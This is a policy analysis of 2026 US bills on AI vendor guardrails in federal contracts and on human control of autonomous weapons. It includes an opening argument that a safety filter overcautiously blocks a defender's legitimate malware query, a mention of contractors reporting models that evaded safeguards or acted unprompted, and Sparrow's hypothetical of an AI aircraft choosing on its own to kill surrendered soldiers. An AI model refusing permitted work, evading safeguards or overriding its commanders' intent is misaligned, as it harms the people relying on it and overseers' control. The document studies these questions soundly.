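The malware case suggests that more guardrails don't always mean more safety. Suppose an Air Force analyst finds a suspicious program on a base's network and asks a model what the program does. Her question looks the same as a hacker's, so the filter blocks the answer, and the attack continues while she works it out by hand. A ban on contracts that require developers to remove safeguards would keep that filter in place, and so would the Coalition's exception for "security" safeguards. Congress would need to let agencies negotiate exceptions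 for trained, authorized users. Developers already make such exceptions, as Anthropic did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

A vendor's rule against use in immigration enforcement is harder to classify as protective or political. The vendor might argue that a faulty model could lead officers to detain American citizens, which would bring the rule within Liccardo's wording. The administration would probably call the rule a political objection. A bill summarized in Congress Docket's *To prohibit the Federal procurement of large language models* would require agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI" principles, including a ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments. A refusal trained into the model could fail that test, but a clause in the usage policy might pass because it doesn't change the model's answers.

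An exemption for models built solely for the government might cover Anthropic's Claude Gov, and so could remove protection from the product in dispute. A better test would be who paid for the model and who owns it. The developer has little claim to control a model that the Pentagon commissioned from scratch and owns the weights to, but it has a stronger claim when the Pentagon licenses a modified version of a commercial model.

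GSA's March draft blurred that difference. According to the Coalition, the government would have permanently owned any customization made for it, and a contractor that found a way to improve safety during federal work could not have used that improvement in commercial products. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the House version of this year's defense bill would also give the Pentagon broad rights by default in software it gets under contract, while the Senate version would limit those rights to noncommercial products. Such rights would not automatically override a usage policy, but they could make it easier for the Pentagon to have someone else modify the software.

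In an emergency, a waiver could lift a contractual limit or switch off a filter within minutes. It would do little about refusals learned in training, because retraining a model would take much longer. Congress would also have to define an emergency. According to Liccardo, the committee's renewal bill would confine the Defense Production Act's priority powers to declared national emergencies, but the United States usually has dozens of those in force at once. Courts may not closely review whether an emergency exists, as the D.C. Circuit's deference over the Iran war suggests. A waiver that expired after 30 days unless Congress extended it would be harder to abuse.

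### Bills on contractors' policies and official pressure

Members of Congress have already drafted limits on how the government may use contracts to influence a company's policies and how officials may press AI companies. Three bills would enforce such limits in different ways, but none would settle the Anthropic dispute.

| | S. 137 | Preventing AI Censorship Act | Banks-Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|
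| Introduced | January 2025, by Steve Daines | June 2026, by Harriet Hageman | October 2026 |
| Who must comply | Federal contractors | Federal employees | The Pentagon and its large AI contractors |
| Main rule | No policies singling out firearms businesses | No pressure on AI providers over viewpoint | Regular reports on security and model behavior |
| Enforcement | Certification, with loss of contracts for violations | Lawsuits by injured citizens | Certification at least every 90 days |

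S. 137 would use federal purchasing power to influence company policy by requiring contractors to certify that they have no policy against firearms businesses or their trade associations and will not adopt one, according to Congress.wiki's summary. The main contractor would have to get the same promise from direct subcontractors whose share exceeds 10 percent of the contract. A company that broke the rule could lose its contract and face suspension or debarment.

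Daines wants the government to refuse to buy from companies because of their policies, whereas a guardrail law would protect companies that have them. A member of Congress could support both by arguing that gun policies are political and AI guardrails are about safety, but would then have to explain whether a ban on surveillance is political or about safety. S. 137 has a useful exception for sole-source purchases. A similar exception in a guardrail law would let an agency press its only possible supplier to remove guardrails. It might have applied to Anthropic in early 2026, when Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

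Hageman's bill is closer to a ban on what officials may ask of AI developers. According to the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), citizens could sue a federal employee who coerces, directs or encourages an AI provider to alter outputs or training because of viewpoint. The bill also covers pressure to deny people access because of their politics, or to collect their prompts to surveil lawful expression. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that the House sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on June 11.

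Michael would probably not have broken this law by asking Anthropic to accept autonomous warfare, since he was not asking for a change in viewpoint. An official enforcing GSA's "unbiased AI" rule might be more likely to break it. Hageman cites Trump's order against "woke AI" with approval, but an agency that tells a vendor to retrain a model because its answers favor diversity programs is asking for a change based on ideology. The agency would reply that it is removing a distortion. Personal liability would also make contracting officers nervous, and a ban on "encouraging" a change could deter them from reporting an ordinary fault.

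A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require the largest contractors to report more but would not restrict the choice of guardrails. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies would have to report their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior.

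Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered a related amendment. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) defines covered contractors by their work and their access to AI systems, and has no $100 million threshold.

Anthropic's 2025 agreement had a ceiling above that threshold, so the Senate bill would probably have covered the company. Regular reports might have eased the government's fear that Anthropic would secretly alter a later version of Claude. Both sides already understood their disagreement over what the Pentagon could do with the model, and the reports would not have resolved it.

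### Whether Congress should protect guardrails

Supporters of these proposals argue that federal agencies can set terms for the whole AI market. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the US government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services and that its rules can affect how companies develop products. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argues that the Trump administration has regulated AI through means other than ordinary regulation, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). Lee and colleagues, writing about Anthropic, argue that forcing a company to remove its safety architecture is itself an extraordinary act of regulation.

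But the government is a smaller customer for AI than these arguments imply. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Liccardo described the company as worth $380 billion. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, and Claude Gov shows that a developer can make a separate version for the government without changing the one it sells to everyone else. Agencies have much more influence when they punish a company than when they buy from it. A supply-chain designation can frighten off a company's other customers, and the Cato Institute warned that it would show many other companies what the government is willing to do. This argument supports a ban on retaliation better than a ban on demanding that companies remove safety restrictions.

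Supporters also argue that removing a guardrail can endanger people outside the contract. People whose movements an agency tracks have no say in the terms, nor do civilians near a target. The argument is persuasive for surveillance and weapons but weaker for filters on malware or pathogens, because removing a filter for a few cleared defenders leaves it in place for the public, although someone could steal the less restricted model.

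A vendor's guardrail is also an unreliable way to protect outsiders, since it disappears when the agency changes vendors. Members who want to protect outsiders would do better to restrict the government's conduct directly. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who has introduced a bill to do that, argues that the fight with Anthropic might not have happened if such limits had already been law, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. In *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, Raul (2026), who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, also calls for national rules for frontier AI, especially in military and intelligence work.

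Opponents object that Congress should not give private rules the force of law. The objection is strong against a ban on demanding that companies remove restrictions. A company could write a new restriction and federal agencies would have to accept it, though nobody had voted for it. Castro mentions companies that pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. They are free to make that promise, but it would be odd for Congress to forbid the Army to ask them to reconsider. The objection has much less force against protection for disclosed limits, because the agency agreed to them, and almost none against a ban on retaliation, which leaves the agency free to buy elsewhere.

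The remaining difficulty is defining "safety". A narrow definition based on technical reliability would cover Anthropic's weapons limit but probably not its surveillance limit, which is a judgment about privacy. A definition broad enough to cover both could also cover the rule on immigration enforcement. Minimum guardrails would avoid this problem, but Congress would have to choose which ones to require, and Davidson was right that it has not agreed on a list.

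Congress could avoid the need for a definition by passing a narrower rule that a limit on use which a vendor has openly stated is not, by itself, a supply-chain risk. The Information Technology Industry Council's complaint about the designation rested on similar grounds and did not depend on whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Such a rule would protect foolish and political limits as well as sensible ones, but the government would lose little because it could still refuse to buy.

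## What the bills on human control of weapons would require

Most of the autonomous weapons bills that members of Congress introduced in 2026 build on a standard the Pentagon already sets for itself. Making that standard law would stop a defense secretary from dropping it unilaterally, but few of the bills would come close to requiring a person to approve each strike.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

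The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the weapon, the area, the kind of target and the length of the attack. The weapon must then stay within those limits. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

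Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs senior approval again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive senior approval, but not the legal review.

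The directive doesn't require senior approval for many weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected, are exempt. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as radio jammers, are also exempt. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons.

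On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to fielding AI quickly and gave it 90 days to update the directive, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. Whether or not the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline, the order shows how easily a President can reopen a policy that Congress has not put into law. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could also waive parts of the directive.

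### Who would have to decide

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced her *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on March 17, less than three weeks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Four other bills by Democratic senators followed in early June, as the Senate Armed Services Committee prepared the annual defense bill (the NDAA):

- Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*
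- Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which has a similar House bill from Suhas Subramanyam
- Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act
- Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*

In July, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026.

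Slotkin's bill would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It adds "and supervision" to the Pentagon's phrase but does not define it. *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary from her office, says people should set the "left and right parameters" for lethal force. That sounds more like a commander setting limits in advance than an operator approving each strike.

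Coons and Reed try to define the Pentagon's phrase by sorting weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but the levels describe how dangerous a weapon is. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. The bill does not state what a person must do differently for a Level 2 weapon. The Pentagon would have to label each weapon but could decide for itself what the label required.

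Kelly uses a different standard, "ultimate human responsibility". He defines it as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's situation, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This is closer to what campaigners mean by meaningful human control. But the bill's duty to allow supervision and intervention applies only "when appropriate given system design". If engineers build a weapon with no radio link, the Pentagon could argue that supervision is not appropriate to its design. The design requirements also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

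Schiff's bill would make one officer, the "designated commander", accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", so the officer could authorize a type of attack without approving every strike. The officer must have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", and must review any attack on targets that nobody has authorized. But the bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that definition could mean a four-star general thousands of miles away, who would know much less about the target than a captain nearby.

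The House bill's rule on lethal force requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Any one of these is enough, so the Pentagon could choose oversight, the loosest. The rule also applies to the "decision to use such a system", which a commander makes at launch. Beyer said when he announced the bill that no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a person, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. But his bill still seems to allow a supervised weapon to select and attack a person, unless the rule on checking targets prevents it.

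For the first five years, a commander or operator would have to verify "any target" using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The sponsors' wording is weaker than a requirement for a non-AI source, which is how Axios described it. A drone video in which software has drawn boxes around suspected targets is not exclusively generated by AI, so it might qualify. The restriction on AI could even be read as applying only to "data", in which case a second AI system might count as the secondary source.

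Gillibrand's bill is the strictest. It would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy, field or use an autonomous weapon unless it fits one of a few exceptions, mostly for defense. In an attack, the military would generally have to use semi-autonomous weapons, with a person choosing each target or specific group of targets. The bill would also require an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve in writing any "high-consequence" use of AI before deployment. That category includes software that only recommends targets to people.

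| Bill | Who must approve or decide | Main exemptions | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Nobody named; human judgment and supervision over lethal force | None | Defense secretary, for up to a year at a time |
| Gillibrand | A person selects each target or group in most attacks; a senior official approves the use of the system | Supervised local defense, intercepting surface-to-air missiles, non-lethal force against objects | Congress may approve a named system for three years |
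| Schiff | A designated commander, for each engagement or class of engagements | Urgent defense unlikely to hurt anyone, mines, cyber weapons | None |
| Kelly | The Pentagon's test director, for each type of unsupervised weapon | None, though interceptors with human supervision remain lawful | None |
| Coons and Reed | The under secretary for research and engineering, for each type of weapon | Supervised defense against massed attacks, mines, non-lethal cyber weapons | Unmonitored weapons that the secretary finds safer, unless a committee objects |
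| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | A named commander or operator, for each use of force | Missile defense and other interceptors | None |

### Ways around the rules

Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its weapons rule for a system for up to a year and then renew the waiver. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the weapon was no more likely to depart from the commander's intent than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions. Congress would receive notice within five days but could block the waiver only by passing a law.

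Comparing machines with soldiers may be hard, because the military would need a "documented error rate" for soldiers who identify targets in similar conditions and would have to count mistakes the same way for both. If nobody has kept such records, a secretary who took the wording seriously could not sign.

Coons and Reed make a similar comparison but add a check by Congress. Their bill would exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. Their staff may have been referring to this exemption in a memo, quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), that described human oversight and a manual override as lasting "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The bill contains no numerical threshold.

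A court might strike down the committee's power to object. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself, and the same reasoning probably applies to a single committee. If a court struck down that power but kept the rest of the exemption, the secretary would only need to complete the review, make the finding, notify the committees and wait.

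Gillibrand's bill avoids that problem by requiring a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the President must sign, unless Congress overrides a veto. The Pentagon would have to explain why semi-autonomous weapons could not do the job and describe the safeguards against "flash wars", or conflicts that escalate too quickly for people to stop. The bill would limit Senate debate to ten hours and prevent a committee from holding up the request indefinitely. Approval would expire after three years.

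Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other lawmaker had joined Gillibrand's bill when she announced it. Her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA.

### Tests, records and enforcement

A weapon that passes its tests may behave differently after a software update or in a new place. Schiff would require a new review if a variant of an approved weapon differed materially in its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Kelly would require new tests after any significant software update or change in the operating environment. Coons and Reed would require a new review every three years, but would treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified too. They don't explain whether a weapon with the same body but new target-recognition software is substantially similar.

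Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to certify any weapon capable of choosing and attacking targets without supervision before the military could field it. The director's office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, and its tests would include people trying to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request this year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With so little money, the office might approve weapons slowly or badly.

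Coons and Reed also give that office a large role in testing, but they assign the main review to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. He handled the Anthropic negotiations, and his job includes developing new technology for the military. The current directive divides the decision among three officials. Under the Coons-Reed bill, Michael would decide alone at the development stage and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. During a conflict, he could also waive an updated legal review for "longer than one year," with no stated limit.

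Kelly and Schiff would both require the Pentagon to record how a weapon selected its targets and what its operators did. These records could help investigators learn whether a wrongful strike resulted from the software, the operator or the original order. Both senators also want a central database of weapon failures. Kelly's would include near misses and be modeled on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report safety problems.

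| Bill | Testing | Records | Nuclear weapons | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Needed for a waiver | No general rule | No AI to execute a launch or detonation | Notice to Congress of each waiver |
| Gillibrand | Realistic tests before deployment | Logs for audits and investigations | No AI to select targets, launch or detonate | No excepted weapon without the secretary's certification |
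| Schiff | Before and after fielding, with quarterly cyber tests | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions, incidents | No removing people from decisions critical to nuclear use | Pentagon must stop using noncompliant systems |
| Kelly | Hostile tests, including jamming | As in Schiff's bill, plus near misses | No rule | No unsupervised weapon without the test director's certification |
| Coons and Reed | Realistic tests, with a new review every three years | System data after initial tests | No AI for the decision to launch | Yearly reports to Congress until 2037 |
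| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | No rule | Identity of the responsible people | No rule | One report to Congress |

The bills differ more on nuclear weapons than they appear to. If a President ordered a launch and an AI system carried it out, Slotkin's ban would apply because AI executed the launch, but Coons and Reed's would not because a person made the decision. Gillibrand's bill would also forbid using AI to select nuclear targets. Schiff's wording resembles the 2022 nuclear policy in which the Biden administration promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a President's decision.

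None of the six bills sets a penalty or lets an injured person sue. Officers could still face military discipline for disobeying orders implementing a new law. Otherwise, Congress would depend on reports, certifications and its control of the budget to enforce it. The bill from Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs would require the Pentagon to report how far the new rules had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would be useful even to the bill's opponents.

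Schiff's bill has the toughest enforcement provisions, but they are inconsistent. The Pentagon would have to review its weapons within a year of enactment and "immediately cease all use" of any that failed to comply. Yet the bill also asks for the justification, "if any", for continuing to use such a weapon while the Pentagon fixes it. A defense secretary could cite that request as evidence that Congress expected some noncompliant weapons to stay in service.

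### When the radio link fails

Suppose a commander sends 20 loitering munitions over a square of land ten kilometers wide to destroy mobile rocket launchers within an hour. Software on each munition identifies launchers and selects which one to attack, while operators watch on video and can call off any strike. Ten minutes later, the enemy jams the radio link. The munitions can still track their position and remaining time and identify launchers, but nobody can see what they are doing or call them back.

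These munitions are autonomous weapons because the commander selected a class of vehicle and let software choose the individual launchers. The exemptions for intercepting incoming attacks don't apply. No new order can reach the munitions after the jamming begins, so engineers must decide in advance whether a munition that loses contact keeps searching for launchers, circles or comes down harmlessly.

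Directive 3000.09 would probably let the attack continue if the weapon had passed senior review, because the munitions can still keep to the area, time and type of target the commander chose. Losing the link would matter only if they could no longer do that, for example because the jamming also disrupted their navigation.

Under Gillibrand's bill, the attack could not normally begin. The Pentagon might argue that the munitions are semi-autonomous, because her definition includes homing weapons that lock on to a target after launch. But those weapons qualify only when used with tactics that make it likely they will find only the targets an operator selected. If scouts had found one battery of six launchers and the commander had sent the munitions to that spot, the argument might work, and losing the link would make no difference. The argument would be much weaker for a search across 100 square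 kilometers. Congress could also have approved the munitions by joint resolution, and the limits in that approval would then be the main guide.

Schiff's bill covers this situation. An unmanned system that loses its link must not select and engage "individual targets, specific target groups, or general classes or specific types of targets" that an authorized operator has not already selected. No operator had selected any individual launcher, which suggests that the munitions must stop. But the commander had selected launchers as a class, and the bill's list includes classes. Requiring prior selection of every individual target would make the words about classes useless, a result courts try to avoid.

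Schiff probably wanted the attack to stop. Elsewhere in the bill, he specifies that a general class of targets is not a "specific target group". The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, but it mentioned only individual targets and specific groups. By adding classes to the list, Schiff may have weakened the rule he was trying to extend.

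Kelly's bill also covers jamming, but it would probably let a jammed weapon continue its attack. The bill would require a way for people to take manual control of a weapon when an enemy jams it, but only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that manual control makes no sense for a small munition that has lost its only radio link. The test director would still have to certify the weapon after testing it under jamming, so the military should at least know how it behaves when jammed.

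The Coons-Reed bill doesn't settle whether the attack must stop, but its text leans toward stopping. A weapon can pass the bill's design review if it is built to complete its attack within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions, as these munitions are. Only a weapon without such a design must stop or get more operator input. But the bill also requires personnel to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons and to keep a way of shutting off one that misbehaves, and the jamming makes both impossible. The bill includes a special exemption for weapons without continuous monitoring, which would hardly be necessary if ordinary weapons could go unmonitored. With that exemption, the attack could probably continue.

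Under Slotkin's bill, whether the attack has to stop depends on what "supervision" means. If an operator must supervise the weapon until it strikes, the attack has to stop. If supervision need only be "appropriate", the Pentagon could argue that ten minutes of watching and tight limits were enough. The secretary could settle the matter with a waiver, but he would have to issue it before the mission because he can't delegate that power to a commander in the field.

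For Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs, the hard question is what counts as a target. A person approved the decision to use the munitions, so the general rule on lethal force allows the attack. But for the first five years only, someone must also verify "any target". If that means each individual launcher, the munitions would have to stop once the operators lost their video. If it means launchers in that square, the commander could have checked satellite photographs or a patrol's report before launch.

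Congress could remove most of this uncertainty by adding one sentence that either allows a weapon that loses contact to continue within the limits set at launch or permits attacks only on targets that a person has individually selected. A phrase such as "appropriate levels" would leave that choice with the Pentagon.

### If the Pentagon changes the directive

Slotkin's bill cites the Pentagon directive of January 25, 2023, by date. It would hold the Pentagon to that version, even if the Pentagon later revises it, for uses of AI in autonomous weapons that her ban on lethal force does not cover. The ban itself uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not tie its meaning to the 2023 text.

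Barrett took the opposite approach in June, when he offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the House version of the NDAA. It would ban autonomous weapons from using offensive lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment, but would allow a waiver, with no time limit, for an imminent threat to national security. It takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09 without specifying which version, so the Pentagon could argue that changing the definition in the directive would change what the law covers. The amendment has no rule on lost communications, and the jammed attack would probably remain lawful wherever the directive allowed it.

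The July bill from Barrett and his cosponsors has its own definition and adds its rules to those in the directive "or any successor regulation", so the bill's rules would still apply if the Pentagon loosened its policy. Schiff and Kelly also set their own standards, although Kelly's qualifications leave the Pentagon a good deal of discretion.

Kelly's language would make it harder to field an untested weapon or one that gave commanders no control, but it would not require a person to take part in each strike. Small Wars Journal therefore overstated the effect when it reported that Kelly's language would effectively override Trump's June memorandum by blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain".

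### Where the legislation stands

The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which it approved 18 to 9 in the second week of June. Slotkin had told NOTUS the week before that she expected her bill to be in the starting text, according to *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee instead largely followed Coons and Reed and added substantial parts of Kelly's bill. Republicans, who hold the majority, accepted the language as part of the base text.

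The committee would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility", and would put the directive's review process into statute. Like Kelly, it would create a database of failures and near misses. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would need a fail-safe for manual control. The effect on the jammed munitions would depend partly on whether the fail-safe requirement includes Kelly's exception for "system design". Without the exception, the Pentagon might have to build the munitions to break off their attack when they lost contact.

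Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's measure as essentially a ban on using autonomous technology to launch nuclear weapons or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. But the committee did not ban autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The Arms Control Association says the bill largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. Kelly voted against the NDAA, citing its $1.15 trillion cost, even though it included much of his language.

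The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version 44 to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk. Barrett's amendment is dated June 16, after that vote.

The NDAA was still moving through Congress in late November 2026. The two chambers must agree on one text before it goes to Trump. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" seems to have the best chance of surviving, since it appears in the Senate committee's text and a House Republican's amendment, and the Pentagon already uses it. A firm rule on lost communications or a ban like Gillibrand's looks much less likely.

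The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when the members elected in November take their seats. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Congress often finishes the NDAA in December, and it overrode Trump's veto of one on January 1, 2021, two days before that Congress ended.

The party that controls each chamber in 2027 will choose the chair of its armed services committee, who prepares the first draft of that chamber's next NDAA. Party control may matter less for autonomous weapons than for other issues, because a Republican majority has already accepted a text by two Democrats. Trump will be President whichever party leads Congress, and a bill he vetoes would need two-thirds of each chamber to become law.

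## The case for writing human control into statute

Some supporters of a statute on autonomous weapons would be content to write the Pentagon's current standard into law, while others want a person to approve every strike.

A group of faith leaders and scholars asked for a strict "human-in-the-loop" requirement in an April 17, 2026 letter to the armed services committees, which ARI (2026) published. A person would have to examine any target that AI recommends, confirm that the strike is lawful and authorize it. The signers included several rabbis, a Catholic monsignor and the co-directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government. They would allow exceptions for emergencies and for missile defense, where delay is dangerous. Few of the bills in Congress go that far, so arguments for the faith leaders' rule do not always support the bills.

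### A policy that the Pentagon can rewrite

The simplest argument is that a limit on lethal force should outlast the officials it restrains. The defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without Congress, and the faith leaders add that its waivers could let officials quietly bypass the safeguards. In a June 3 letter, ARI (2026) and two other advocacy groups quoted Vice President JD Vance telling Air Force cadets that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". The groups asked Congress to turn that principle into law.

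Emil Michael's testimony at a Senate hearing on May 19 is some of the best evidence for this argument. Senator Joni Ernst noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, and asked whether its policies were keeping pace. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected it to change more often than in the past, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

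Michael's reasons are also the best objection to a statute. He wants machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and interceptors in space that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. The risks differ by system, and a law written for today's drones could be a poor fit for future weapons.

But neither of his examples involves a machine choosing a person to kill, and the faith leaders already exempt missile defense. Congress also passes a defense bill every year, which gives it a chance to correct mistakes. This reply works well for a short rule about who decides to kill, but less well for detailed engineering requirements, which will become outdated sooner.

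A statute could also cover agencies that the directive does not. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. A law that applied only to the Pentagon would also leave out the CIA.

### Who answers for a machine's choice

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign to anyone and how much strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the idea central to the debate over autonomous weapons.

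In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should be tried when an AI does it.

He rejected each candidate. The programmers may have warned the military about the risk, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the machine's choice, so punishing the commander would be unfair. Punishing the machine is pointless unless it can suffer.

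Sparrow's other premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If no one can, he argued, we treat our enemies "like vermin". He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, and compared them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to make their own choices but too immature to be blamed for them.

Sparrow thought human approval of each lethal decision would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He expected militaries to abandon the practice eventually, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can attack the radio link between a weapon and its operator. If he is right about these pressures, a policy the military can change on its own is a poor safeguard.

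Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (2015) made a legal version of the argument. A crime requires a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act. A machine has no guilty mind, and neither does a commander who neither intended nor foresaw the attack. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But the doctrine applies only if the subordinate committed a crime, which a machine cannot do, and the superior knew or had reason to know about it.

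*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a long gap between authorization and attack makes the problem worse, because the commander who authorized the mission can deny knowing what the weapon would do. The paper and Human Rights Watch agree that the government that used the weapon would still be responsible under international law. That responsibility might lead to compensation, but it would not send anyone to prison.

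Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, used Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They argued that the adults who arm child soldiers are plainly responsible for the resulting killings, because it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it. They said the same of officers and politicians who deploy a machine that cannot do its job competently. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, because the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors.

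These replies are convincing for the weapons now expected. A loitering munition that searches for rocket launchers has no aims of its own, and Sparrow himself accepted that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, for which the commander is responsible. The legal gap is harder to dismiss, because a careless commander can deserve blame without the intent or knowledge that a war crimes conviction usually requires. American military law fills part of that gap by punishing negligent dereliction of duty, though much more lightly than a war crime.

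Simpson and Müller still want regulation. They compare a weapon to a bridge, which engineers build to withstand a specified load. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger one would have wasted money. A weapon could likewise kill the wrong person while meeting a fair standard of reliability. Governments have a duty to set and enforce that standard. This argument supports Senator Kelly's testing requirements more than it supports the faith leaders' rule on approval.

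Congress could also narrow the gap by naming the responsible person in advance. Sen. Slotkin's office describes human accountability as "at the core of military command and control", and the bills from Senator Schiff and Representative Beyer would each identify a commander or operator. The choice of person matters. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarizes a test from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, under which outcomes should be traceable to a human who understood what the system could do. A captain who trained with the weapon might pass that test, but a distant four-star general, who could be the person identified under Schiff's wording, probably would not.

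### Judgments the law of war asks of people

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule called proportionality. Human Rights Watch doubted that machines could reliably meet either requirement. Telling a fighter from a frightened civilian may depend on tone of voice or body language. On proportionality, Human Rights Watch quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, which calls it "a question of common sense and good faith for military commanders".

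Some supporters of U.S. legislation make the same argument. Representative Sara Jacobs told Axios that her bill would uphold America's "commitments to international humanitarian law". The Center for American Progress called for guardrails in the defense bill in October, partly to make sure the Pentagon meets its legal obligations as it develops military AI.

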